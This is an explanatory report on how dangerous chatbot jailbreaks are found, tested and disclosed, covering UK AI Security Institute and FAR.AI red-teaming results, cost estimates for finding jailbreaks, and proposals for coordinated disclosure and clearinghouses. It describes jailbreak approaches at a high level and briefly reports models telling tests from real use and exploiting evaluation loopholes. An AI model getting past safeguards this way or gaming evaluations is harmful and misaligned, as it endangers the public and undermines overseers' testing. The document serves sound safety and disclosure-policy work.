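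Anthropic promised on 30 June to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, so people who report one to the company can expect officials to learn of it. This may reassure someone who fears the company will bury the report, but a foreign researcher whose own access depends on Washington might prefer to say nothing.

Some of the people involved also faced personal criticism. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched". In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) describes the hostility between the administration and Anthropic before the order. Two days later, Kahn relayed an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's choice of her might have worsened the dispute. If that account is accurate, independent experts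 have a reason to refuse when a developer asks them to check a finding. Such refusals would make private reports harder to assess, because only one outside expert is known to have checked even Amazon's paper.

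## What can be inferred when nobody has posted a dangerous finding?

The public posts about Fable 5 gave no hint of Amazon's report, so anyone who took them for a complete list of findings was mistaken. In other cases, a lack of posts is good evidence that a chatbot doesn't have a particular flaw. How good the evidence is depends on how many people would have found the flaw and how likely they were to post about it.

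### From a finding to a post

A dangerous capability reaches the public only if someone gets the chatbot to show it, recognises it as dangerous and posts it. The expected number of posts is therefore

people who try × share who succeed × share who recognise it × share who post

Suppose 2,000 people ask a chatbot for weapons-relevant help and 2%, or 40 people, get sound instructions. If a quarter of those 40 can tell that the instructions are sound, and each of these ten people has a 1% chance of posting what they found, the expected number of posts is 0.1.

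Mild findings are much more likely than dangerous ones to become public, because they are easier to recognise and finders have less reason to withhold them. Anyone can recognise an insult or a lockpicking lesson, but the novices Zhang and colleagues tested were often wrong about biology even when they felt certain.

The posts therefore give a distorted picture of the findings. The example below uses invented posting rates for 1,000 findings that their finders have recognised.

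| Severity | Findings | Share of findings | Posting rate | Expected posts | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900 | 90% | 30% | 270 | 98.3% |
| Serious | 90 | 9% | 5% | 4.5 | 1.6% |
| Weapons-relevant | 10 | 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 0.04% |

The public would see about 275 posts. Weapons-relevant findings make up 1% of what people found but only 0.04% of what they are expected to post, so the public record understates their share by a factor of about 27. There is about a 10% chance that any of the ten weapons-relevant findings appears. If those ten didn't exist, the expected number of posts would fall from 274.6 to 274.5, which no reader could notice.

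### How much silence should change an estimate

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the absence of a post should change their estimate of the probability that a danger exists. They compare how likely silence would be if the danger existed with how likely it would be if it didn't.

Suppose a reader starts with a 50% estimate that a weapons-relevant jailbreak exists for some chatbot. Anyone who finds it posts about it with probability 1%, independently of the others. If no such jailbreak exists, someone falsely claims to have one 1% of the time, so the chance of silence is 99%. If the jailbreak exists and five people have found it, the chance that all five keep quiet is 0.99^5, or about 95.1%. After seeing no posts, the reader's estimate should be

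0.951 ÷ (0.951 + 0.99) ≈ 49%

The starting estimate of 50% cancels out. With more finders, silence becomes stronger evidence.

| People who would have found it | Expected posts if it exists | Chance of silence if it exists | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 49% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 60.5% | 38% |
| 100 | 1 | 36.6% | 27% |
| 300 | 3 | 4.9% | 5% |

Silence is informative only if the reader would have expected a post had the jailbreak existed. A large number of finders isn't enough if each is very unlikely to post. Suppose 300 people would find the jailbreak if it existed, and each would have a 0.1% chance of posting it. The expected number of posts would be 0.3, so silence would lower a 50% estimate that the jailbreak exists only to about 43%.

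Many people could find a flaw that is widespread and takes little technical skill to use. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* describes one that became public. Researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by putting their requests into verse. If nobody has reported a similar weakness in a popular chatbot after months of use, the chatbot probably doesn't have one.

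One of the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks took an expert seven hours to find, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Few people could find such a jailbreak, but seven hours of expert work costs a government or a well-organised criminal group very little. Public silence is therefore least informative about dangers that these attackers can find but hobbyists can't.

Silence also becomes stronger evidence the longer it lasts. If one person a week finds the jailbreak, a first month without a post reflects the decisions of about four people and leaves the estimate at 49%. A year without one reflects 52 decisions and lowers the estimate to about 37%.

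### When finders stay silent together

The calculation assumes that finders decide independently, but shared norms and NDAs link their decisions. Suppose 300 people have found the jailbreak, and there is a 50% chance that they all follow a norm against posting such things. If they don't, each posts with probability 2%. Each person's overall chance of posting is still 1%, but silence now lowers the estimate only to about 34%, compared with 5% if they decided independently. Adding another 10,000 finders would make almost no difference, because the norm would keep them quiet too.

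NDAs reduce the number of people whose silence is evidence. If 280 of the 300 have signed a contract that forbids them to publish, and the other 20 each post with probability 1%, silence lowers the estimate only to about 45%. Bounties and testing firms recruit the people who can find difficult jailbreaks, so contracts probably weaken the evidence about those jailbreaks most. A developer may truthfully say that outsiders tested its model for thousands of hours without publishing a serious jailbreak, but if the testers weren't allowed to publish one, this isn't evidence that they found none. The developer's own statement of what the testers found is better evidence.

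Some people keep their findings quiet even when no contract requires it. The Spokesman-Review reports that some people hoard the new jailbreaks they discover. An outsider can't tell how many of a chatbot's users do this, so they can't work out how many posts to expect.

Silence would be more informative if finders were more willing to post. If each of five finders had a 20% chance of announcing that the jailbreak existed, silence would lower the estimated probability that it exists from 50% to about 25%, even if none published the method.

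### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute gives outsiders evidence that doesn't depend on volunteers' willingness to post. Its experts pose as attackers and record how long it takes them to find universal jailbreaks. The jailbroken model's answers must be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

| Test | Field | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed systems released six months apart, 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes for one and over 7 hours for the other |
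| Different kinds of request, reported in December 2025 | Biology and other harmful content | 5 hours for biology and 10 minutes for the other content |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, reported in May 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before its launch in 2026 | Cybersecurity | A universal jailbreak in every round of testing, some within hours |

The comparison between kinds of request comes from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team. He also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers put much of their safeguard effort into biology, so a chatbot that is hard to break on questions about pathogens may still be easy to break on other subjects.

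The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports the six-hour test of ChatGPT, which is probably the same test that Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes. In the test Digital Watch describes, a universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, and also when the model had to carry out a task over several turns.

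The results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's own documentation, as summarised in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent. The jailbreaks supported long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, and they didn't appear to make the model less skilled at them.

In separate work on biosecurity with OpenAI and Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. The public learned roughly how many there were but not how they worked. So at least in biology and cybersecurity, there were serious jailbreaks whose details nobody had posted.

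These tests don't prove that weapons-relevant uplift exists, because a forbidden answer may still be of little use to a novice. OpenAI also gave the institute's testers access that ordinary users don't get. They could examine unreleased safeguards, read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and turn off some protections to test others separately. Someone with an ordinary account would probably need longer than the testers did.

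The time experts need to jailbreak a system could also fall as attackers get better tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute has since listed no new study of how that time has changed across developers, so the most recent figures come from individual tests.

A more capable model is also not necessarily harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition. The scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes good safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them.

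### FAR.AI's search for cheap jailbreaks

FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks to compare the four models on its July 2026 leaderboard. Its staff collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. They then tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model, across five areas of risk, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

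| Model | Found by random attacks | Found by expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

If each success is a separate attack, about 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert-guided ones worked on Grok. A little expertise therefore made a large difference, even with techniques that were already public. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says a person could find some of the building blocks in about 15 minutes with an ordinary web search. Finding a jailbreak for Grok in cybersecurity alone cost $24.

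The costs are estimates of what an attacker who already had FAR.AI's software would spend on the search, so they leave out the work of building it. They are not black-market prices. For the two strongest models, they are only lower limits because the search never succeeded.

FAR.AI's zeros are more informative than a lack of public posts, because FAR.AI reports how many attacks it tried and counts all the successes. But even if 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the test doesn't cover techniques outside the collection. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, although the UK AI Security Institute had found one in every round of testing before the launch. Both results can be right, because the institute had better access and could invent new attacks, and OpenAI says it blocked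 the specific attacks the institute reported.

### What reaches the incident database

Much of the public record of AI failures comes from people who had no special access. The AI Incident Database collects cases from journalists, users and researchers. Piao and colleagues took 1,130 incidents from it, up to December 2024, and linked 320 of them to 47 of the AI vendors in their study.

Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the linked incidents, and misinformation made up 15%. These content-safety problems therefore accounted for 41%, the largest group but less than half. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up another 25%, and breaches of privacy 11%. (The paper's results section counts 319 incidents, one fewer than its methods section.)

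This is roughly what we would expect from the model of findings and posts. A racist answer is easy to recognise, safe to show in a newspaper and embarrassing to the company. A sound answer about a pathogen has none of these advantages for a reporter. Piao and colleagues warn that the database favours newsworthy events, and that technical flaws may not appear in it promptly because companies fix them quietly or because nobody detects the attacker.

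But the same pattern could arise if chatbots often produced offensive content and almost never gave useful help with weapons. The database can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many incidents of each kind went unreported. The database also goes back to 2011 and covers many AI systems other than chatbots.

### Why the sources aren't like for like

The institute's 100% success rate, FAR.AI's two failures out of four models, and the small number of weapons cases in the press measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable.

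| Source | What it measures | Who looks | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Whatever finders choose to publish | Anyone with an account | Often the method, seldom a complete dangerous answer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Expert time needed for a universal jailbreak | Specialists with special access | Times and success, often without the system's name |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Number of universal jailbreaks and the cost of finding one | Researchers with a fixed set of attacks | Results for named models, with selected examples |
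| Piao and colleagues | Publicly reported failures and harms | Journalists, users and researchers | Descriptions of individual incidents |

The institute and FAR.AI also define a universal jailbreak differently. FAR.AI requires it to work on at least three quarters of the requests in one field, while the institute also requires that it hardly reduce the accuracy of the answers, so a technique could pass FAR.AI's test and fail the institute's. No one can convert seven hours of a specialist's time into a dollar figure comparable to FAR.AI's without knowing what tools the specialist had.

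None of these sources measures how often people have used chatbots to make real progress towards a weapon. But the two testing programmes show that a lack of public weapons findings is a poor reason to believe a chatbot's safeguards would stop a determined expert.

### Does it matter, if developers fix the flaws?

The public may not need to know about these findings. According to The Star, the institute's team shares the problems it finds with the companies. If a developer fixes a jailbreak before anyone misuses it, users are safer and attackers have learned nothing. Publishing the working method would only have added risk. This is a good argument for private reporting, and it is hard to dispute when the finding involves weapons instructions.

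It is a less convincing argument for hiding that a finding existed at all. Outsiders who never hear of the finding lose three things.

#### Independent checks

Developers mostly report on their own repairs. OpenAI's statement that it blocked the institute's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show that no others remain.

OpenAI says its published account of GPT-5.6's safeguards summarizes an internal report, which contains further details that could help attackers. It has written four scenarios for new biological threats and shown them only to selected outside parties. In tests based on these scenarios, its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers wrote. The secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents readers from judging whether the missed 6.5% were trivial or the most dangerous prompts.

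Bengio and colleagues report that tests before launch could also miss dangerous capabilities, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Members of the public test the finished product under real conditions. If the people who find the worst problems tell only the developer, nobody else can check whether those earlier tests were good enough.

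#### Comparison between developers

A private report may help one company improve its model, but customers can't learn from it how that model compares with others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that developers have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. For example, OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

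That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show whether Astra is safer than Claude or Gemini, and it can't be compared with FAR.AI's results. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's tests but withstood FAR.AI's whole search. OpenAI's percentage appears to describe the model's own refusals, while a complete product also has filters that can block answers the model would have given.

The institute could make such comparisons but chooses not to publish most of them. It says its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is not meant to compare particular models or developers, so the report is little help to a hospital or ministry choosing a chatbot.

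Comparing chatbots also matters for public safety, because an attacker refused by one can try another. Someone with $300 and FAR.AI's software would expect to fail on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but succeed on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Further private repairs to the first two models wouldn't stop this person.

#### Public pressure

Customers, journalists and legislators can't press a company to fix a problem they have never heard of. This matters little when the company acts promptly on private reports, but Mindgard says Moonshot responded only after the BBC asked about its Kimi models.

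Governments lose information too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. When findings stay private, every government without a testing agreement with the developers has to wait longer for that evidence. A legislator who sees only embarrassing posts may reasonably write rules about embarrassing content and postpone rules about weapons.

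These losses are smaller when testers publish results without methods. FAR.AI's leaderboard already lets people compare four named models.

### Treating silence as proof of danger

Taking silence as a sign of hidden danger is the opposite mistake, and people may make it after learning how many findings go unpublished. In the Bayes example, silence either lowers the estimate from 50% or leaves it there, however few people have found the jailbreak.

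If a post would make a danger seem more likely, the lack of a post must make it seem at least slightly less likely. With five potential finders, a post would raise the estimate from 50% to about 83%, and silence lowers it to about 49%. The rise is much larger than the fall because posts are much rarer than silence. Someone who becomes more worried whether or not anyone posts isn't learning anything from the evidence.

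When silence is uninformative, the reader should keep their original estimate, which needn't be 50%. A reader who thought there was a 5% chance of a weapons-relevant jailbreak should still think it is about 5% after five finders have kept quiet. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, or a laboratory trial showing that chatbots help novices, would be a better reason to change that estimate.

Silence can be a warning when people used to publish on the subject. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. He was right, but he had good reason to expect papers, because the same scientists had been publishing them a few years earlier.

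Chatbot users have never regularly published complete weapons findings, so there is no comparable stream of posts that could stop. If a prolific jailbreaker went quiet after joining OpenAI's biology bounty, an outsider could infer little from it, because the NDA would require their silence whether or not they had broken the model.

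## How can a dangerous finding be made known without spreading it?

Once developers have fixed a jailbreak, a short public notice could say that it existed, how severe it was and how long the fix took, without revealing the method or the dangerous answers. No organisation is known to run the whole process behind such notices for weapons-relevant jailbreaks, but several groups have proposed how to do it, and some parts already exist.

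Suppose a biology student finds a prompt that gets three chatbots to answer detailed questions about a dangerous pathogen. Companies A and B run their chatbots on their own servers. Company C's model is open-weight, so anyone can download it. The student has signed no contract and wants the flaw fixed.

### Writing the report

An engineer who receives the student's report has to be able to repeat what she did. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard flaw report for this purpose. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, the report identifies the system, gives the time of the test, explains the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy that the answer violates. It also carries tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first. If the flaw is a bad answer from a chatbot, the finder should add how often it appears. If the student's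 prompt worked 83 times out of 100, an engineer who tries it once and gets a refusal knows to try again.

Existing forms for reporting AI flaws vary widely. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had from seven to 53 fields. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the reporter had accessed it, although developers need both to find the fault.

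Longpre and colleagues also built their own form, FLARE-AI, which anyone can use on the web. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and hides questions that don't apply. By default it stores nothing. The student can download her finished report and send it herself, or pick recipients from a list.

FLARE-AI's form first asks whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, FLARE-AI refers the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. The form has no similar check for weapons instructions, although a British user who saves a chatbot's answer about weapons may also need a legal excuse for having it.

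The proposals conflict over anonymity. Longpre and Appel want developers to accept anonymous reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreak reports for the whole industry and check the identity of everyone who submits one. Identity checks would make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers, but they would also deter people who fear a ban or a visit from the police. A clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports and check identities only when someone wants payment or access to other people's findings.

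### Grading by an outsider

At present, the developer usually decides how dangerous a finding is, and it has a reason to rate the danger low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for a specialist in biosecurity or cybersecurity to apply them. Under their proposal, a finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would publish how many times this happened. Later, the clearinghouse would do the grading with help from outside specialists.

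Like the bounties' test questions, very detailed grading rules could reveal which steps towards a weapon matter most. The published version could describe how accurate and complete an answer must be for each grade and leave the list of steps to the graders.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University is the nearest thing to an independent grader today. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI together with the university's AI Security Incident Response Team. Both groups specialise in security, so they could judge an exploit but would probably need a biologist to judge the student's report. Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute work with biologists, but they aren't known to grade reports from strangers.

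Independent checking is rare even in published research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten AI safety papers and found that no independent group had verified the central claim of any of them. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, and he coded them alone, but the upper end of his interval for the share of papers with verified claims is only about 28%.

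### Telling every affected developer

The student tested three chatbots, but her prompt may work on others. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI project and heads threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, points out that someone reporting a weakness doesn't usually check all the companies whose chatbots might share it. Reporting to each company is also slow, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

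FLARE-AI is meant to replace those forms with a single one. It identifies the models named in a report, suggests which developers, government agencies and databases should receive it, and sends each the same machine-readable file. Reports can also be sent to VINCE, the platform on which the CERT Coordination Center handles software flaws. If the center's reviewers think a report warrants it, they will contact the affected companies and arrange disclosure. They can also give the flaw a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and publish a note about it.

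FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its makers did not say how many reports it had delivered, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates to future research. The link to the CERT Coordination Center is progress, but it doesn't yet show that a report of a jailbreak affecting three chatbots would reach all three companies.

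Each extra recipient raises the chance that the method leaks. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the overall chance is about 6% with three recipients and 22% with 12. It would therefore be safer to send a summary widely and the method only to companies whose models it affects. FLARE-AI sends some reports by email, which is adequate for a summary but a poor way to send a working weapons jailbreak.

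*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), supports this kind of division. The ministry wants evaluators to be as open as they safely can, and distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to repair the system. The student's finding might be divided among them as follows.

| Part of the finding | Affected developers | Government testers and graders | The public |
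|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and severity | At once | At once | After the fix or a deadline |
| Method | At once | If they need to test it | Withheld |
| Dangerous answers | Only what engineers need | Only the specialists who grade them | Withheld |

Finders in the biology bounties can't follow this table, because their non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers the whole finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs that would nearly match the table. Finders would still have to keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they could inform governments and other affected developers, and could describe the work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. No developer is known to have adopted these terms for biology.

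Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to notify governments and developers at the same time. A government that is told early can warn hospitals or test the jailbreak itself. It can also overreact, and after the Fable 5 shutdown, a developer might hesitate to join a scheme that sends every serious report to officials. An independent grade would help because officials would receive an assessment of the danger along with the alarming claim.

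### Would a clearinghouse become a target?

A single collection of working jailbreaks for every leading chatbot would be very valuable to a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that keeping information about flaws in one place attracts attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not store the reports.

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would need to keep more information. They want it to publish statistics and perhaps host shared data for training developers' filters. The statistics are easy to make safe because they require only dates, grades and model names. The training data is more dangerous because it would have to include examples of jailbreaks for a filter to learn to recognise them.

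How much an intruder could steal depends largely on what the clearinghouse deletes. Suppose it receives ten jailbreaks a month and developers fix each one within a month. It would hold about ten at any time if it deleted each method after the fix, but 120 after a year if it deleted nothing. Most of those would no longer work on the original chatbot, but some might work on another, and open-weight models would remain vulnerable. However, once a method was deleted, nobody could check whether the clearinghouse had graded the finding correctly. The clearinghouse should avoid storing the chatbot's dangerous answers, because they remain dangerous after the jailbreak is fixed.

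Thieves could already steal jailbreaks from developers' inboxes, but a shared clearinghouse would let them get every company's weaknesses in a single break-in.

### Embargo, fix and retest

Once the companies know about the jailbreak, they need time to fix it. Longpre and Appel propose that a central body, a Disclosure Coordination Center, set the publication date and decide on requests for more time. Each AI developer now decides the timing for its own models, and no one is known to set a common date when a weapons jailbreak affects several developers' models.

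Attackers may find a flaw before a long embargo ends. The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* gives figures from the security firm VulnCheck on software flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026. In about 23% of these cases, the first confirmed attack came on or before the day of disclosure. Similar figures don't exist for jailbreaks, but if a student can find a prompt, others can too. This favours a deadline of weeks for chatbots that run on a company's own servers.

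Suppose company A blocks the jailbreak in nine days and company B takes 41. If the coordinator published on day nine, it would tell attackers that a serious jailbreak existed while B's chatbot was still vulnerable to it. The coordinator should wait for B, up to a deadline of perhaps 60 days. Waiting for company C would achieve little, because C can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

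Someone should then check the fixes. If an engineer blocks only the exact wording of the original prompt, the student can change a few words and succeed again. A proper retest would try many variations of the prompt, each many times. If 300 suitably varied attempts all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. The tester should also ask harmless biology questions to check whether the fix has made the chatbot useless to students.

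Government institutes retest some of the jailbreaks they know about, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with Anthropic's new safeguards for Fable 5. An ordinary person who finds a jailbreak can't expect an institute to retest it. The student could repeat her own test if the company hasn't closed her account.

### The public notice

After the retest, the coordinator could report, for example, that one jailbreak got accurate and dangerous biology answers from chatbots made by companies A and B, and that an independent panel graded it as high severity. The coordinator could add that A fixed it in nine days and B in 41, and that 300 further attempts on each chatbot failed. Readers could compare the two companies without learning how the jailbreak worked.

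Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearinghouse to publish summary figures for each model, showing how many jailbreaks people found, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. ISED's guidance implies that such figures should come with a description of the test, a margin of error and any conflict of interest. Without these, a model could look bad merely because more people had tested it.

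Attackers can learn something even from totals. A company that took 41 days to deal with the last jailbreak may be slow again, and an attacker could choose its chatbot for that reason. This risk is real but probably small for models with weak safeguards, because an attacker can already find out which models are weak by trying them. FAR.AI put the cost of finding a jailbreak in Grok 4.5 at $58. Customers and ministries are less likely to run such tests, so they gain more from the figures. The case for publication is weaker when the fix has failed and few attackers would have found the flaw themselves.

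### What if a developer refuses?

All of this depends on companies choosing to take part. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and some organisations have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets announced that HackerOne supported the 2025 proposals, including a central hub. This is not surprising, because they helped write the proposals and HackerOne earns money from running disclosure programmes. Lending an expert or endorsing a paper also does not commit a company to meeting a deadline.

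Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that in ordinary software security, no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. A coordinator can eventually publish without the vendor's consent. If company B ignored the student's report, a coordinator could announce after 60 days that B had not responded to a serious finding. The announcement would carry more weight than the student's own post, because the coordinator would have checked the claim and have no personal quarrel with B.

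The announcement would also draw attention to a chatbot that was still vulnerable. That might be too dangerous for a weapons jailbreak, so the coordinator could instead privately warn governments and B's large business customers. Those customers can threaten to leave, which may get B to act faster than bad publicity would.

Funding is another difficulty, because under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan the participating developers would pay for the clearinghouse's bounties. A clearinghouse that depends on money from OpenAI and Google might hesitate to announce that either had missed a deadline. Government funding would avoid this pressure but might make foreign companies less willing to share their weaknesses. Carnegie Mellon University reports that recent US federal initiatives have called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Such a clearinghouse might handle exploits well but lack anyone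 who can assess a pathogen.

### MLCommons's decision on eight open-weight models

In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops tests for AI, faced the same problem as Company C, a model that nobody can recall. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports how eight open-weight models responded to known jailbreaks. The researchers selected 24 hazardous requests for each of 11 subjects, from defamation to weapons of mass harm, and gave the models every request both directly and inside a jailbreak. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for direct requests to 18.65% for jailbreaks, with the largest increases in violent crime and weapons.

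| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and the drop in its safety under attack; results for each subject, pooled over all eight models | Each model's results for a particular subject or kind of attack |
| Attacks | Broad categories and how well each worked | The specific techniques, the prompts and the code |
| Scoring | The rules for judging answers and the measured error rates | The models that did the judging, their instructions and their thresholds |

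Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because no one can recall a result once it is public. They therefore judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the harm they expected. They considered how severe and widespread that harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether attackers lacked information or only materials. They also asked who was likely to act on the information and whether it had any lawful use. These criteria weighed against publishing information about weapons, because specialised knowledge is one of the main obstacles to making them.

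Pooling results across models hides which one is least safe. If eight models together gave unsafe weapons answers 20% of the time, each might have done so 20% of the time, or one might have done so every time while the other seven averaged under 9%. An attacker can't tell these cases apart, but neither can a hospital that wants to avoid the least safe model.

Maple and colleagues withheld the detailed results partly because of the danger and partly because their automated judge still made too many mistakes for them to calculate a proper margin of error, which they considered necessary for results this sensitive. For most subjects, they intend to publish each model's results once the test is accurate enough. That includes child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts advised that organisations working against it could use the figures. For weapons, they expect never to publish anything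 more detailed than the pooled results.

People from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia worked on the benchmark, so a reader could suspect that industry members were protecting their products. But MLCommons published an overall grade for each model. A developer could have blocked publication only if its licence prohibited such tests, and none did. MLCommons also keeps the full evidence for authorised auditors. So far one of its own member organisations has reviewed the attacks, which is a weaker check than an outside review.

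The overall results may still help attackers choose a model. The three smaller models lost about 21 percentage points of safety on average, compared with 7.57 points for all eight, though three models are too few to be sure that size is the reason. A skilled attacker can retrain any open-weight model to stop refusing, so knowing which one has the weakest safeguards mainly saves effort. It would be a larger concern if the models ran on company servers.

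### A committee that must justify secrecy

MLCommons explained its decisions voluntarily. Navaie proposes a formal procedure for anyone who wants to withhold part of a safety study, and worries that without one, an exception for information hazards could become a cover for "selective opacity".

A committee would meet for each decision and include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the knowledge was proprietary, a company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team, but it would still need a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. Claims used to justify releasing a model would go to a permanent board that records minutes, much like the boards that approve experiments on people.

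The committee would have to put five things in writing:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how likely and how harmful the misuse would be
- whether redaction or controlled access would be enough
- how much the researchers will release, and to whom
- when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider

If any of the five is missing, that is a reason to refuse the request for secrecy, so the burden of proof is on the person who wants to withhold the finding.

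A public log would then record the kinds of material the committee had withheld, the level of access, the date for reconsideration and the names of the members who signed. Anyone could challenge the restriction as too broad, object to the choice of members, or complain that the date had passed. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half its members would have to be people who took no part in the original decision.

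The log is the most useful part of the proposal because it lets readers see that results are being withheld. A company that withheld 40 results and never reconsidered any of them would look bad even to readers who didn't know what the results were. The log's main weakness is that attackers can also use an entry such as "biology, controlled access" to learn where to look. Whoever keeps the log could wait until after a fix to name the model, or group several findings into one entry.

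Navaie designed the procedure for research teams, and a hobbyist who finds a dangerous capability has no committee to consult. A clearinghouse could convene one for them. Navaie tested his scoring system for research papers on a small sample, but the committee is still a proposal.

### Proving what a finder held

The student may also want credit, or protection against a company that later denies the flaw existed. She can get some of both by publishing a cryptographic commitment, which doesn't reveal the jailbreak.

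This relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file, or find a second file that produces the same string.

The student records the prompt, the answers, the model's version and the date in a file, and adds a long random value. She hashes the file and posts the resulting string somewhere that reliably records the date. Months later, she can give the file to a judge or an expert. If they hash it and get the same string, she must have had that exact file when she posted the string.

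The random value prevents anyone from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only the name of a model, a subject and the word "broken", 50 models and 20 subjects would give 1,000 possible files. A laptop could hash them all in an instant and find the match. Adding a random 256-bit value multiplies the number of possible files by about 10^77, which is too many to try.

A match proves that the student had the material by the time she posted the hash. It doesn't prove that the jailbreak worked, that the answers were accurate or that she discovered the method herself. She could have invented the answers or copied someone else's prompt. A dishonest finder could also post hashes of 100 different claims and later reveal only the one that came true. To show that the jailbreak worked, the student needs a trusted tester to run it before the fix, because the old version of the chatbot may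 not be available afterwards.

For a weapons finding, opening the commitment in public would release the secret. The student could instead hash the summary, the method and the answers as three separate files. She could later publish the summary for everyone to check against its hash, and show the method and answers only to a government tester.

### Anthropic's ledger of hashes

Anthropic uses commitments on a large scale for software flaws, but not for jailbreaks of its own models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the model on 7 April as strikingly capable at computer security. Anthropic has since used it and other Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. The company publishes a hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report to the software's maintainers.

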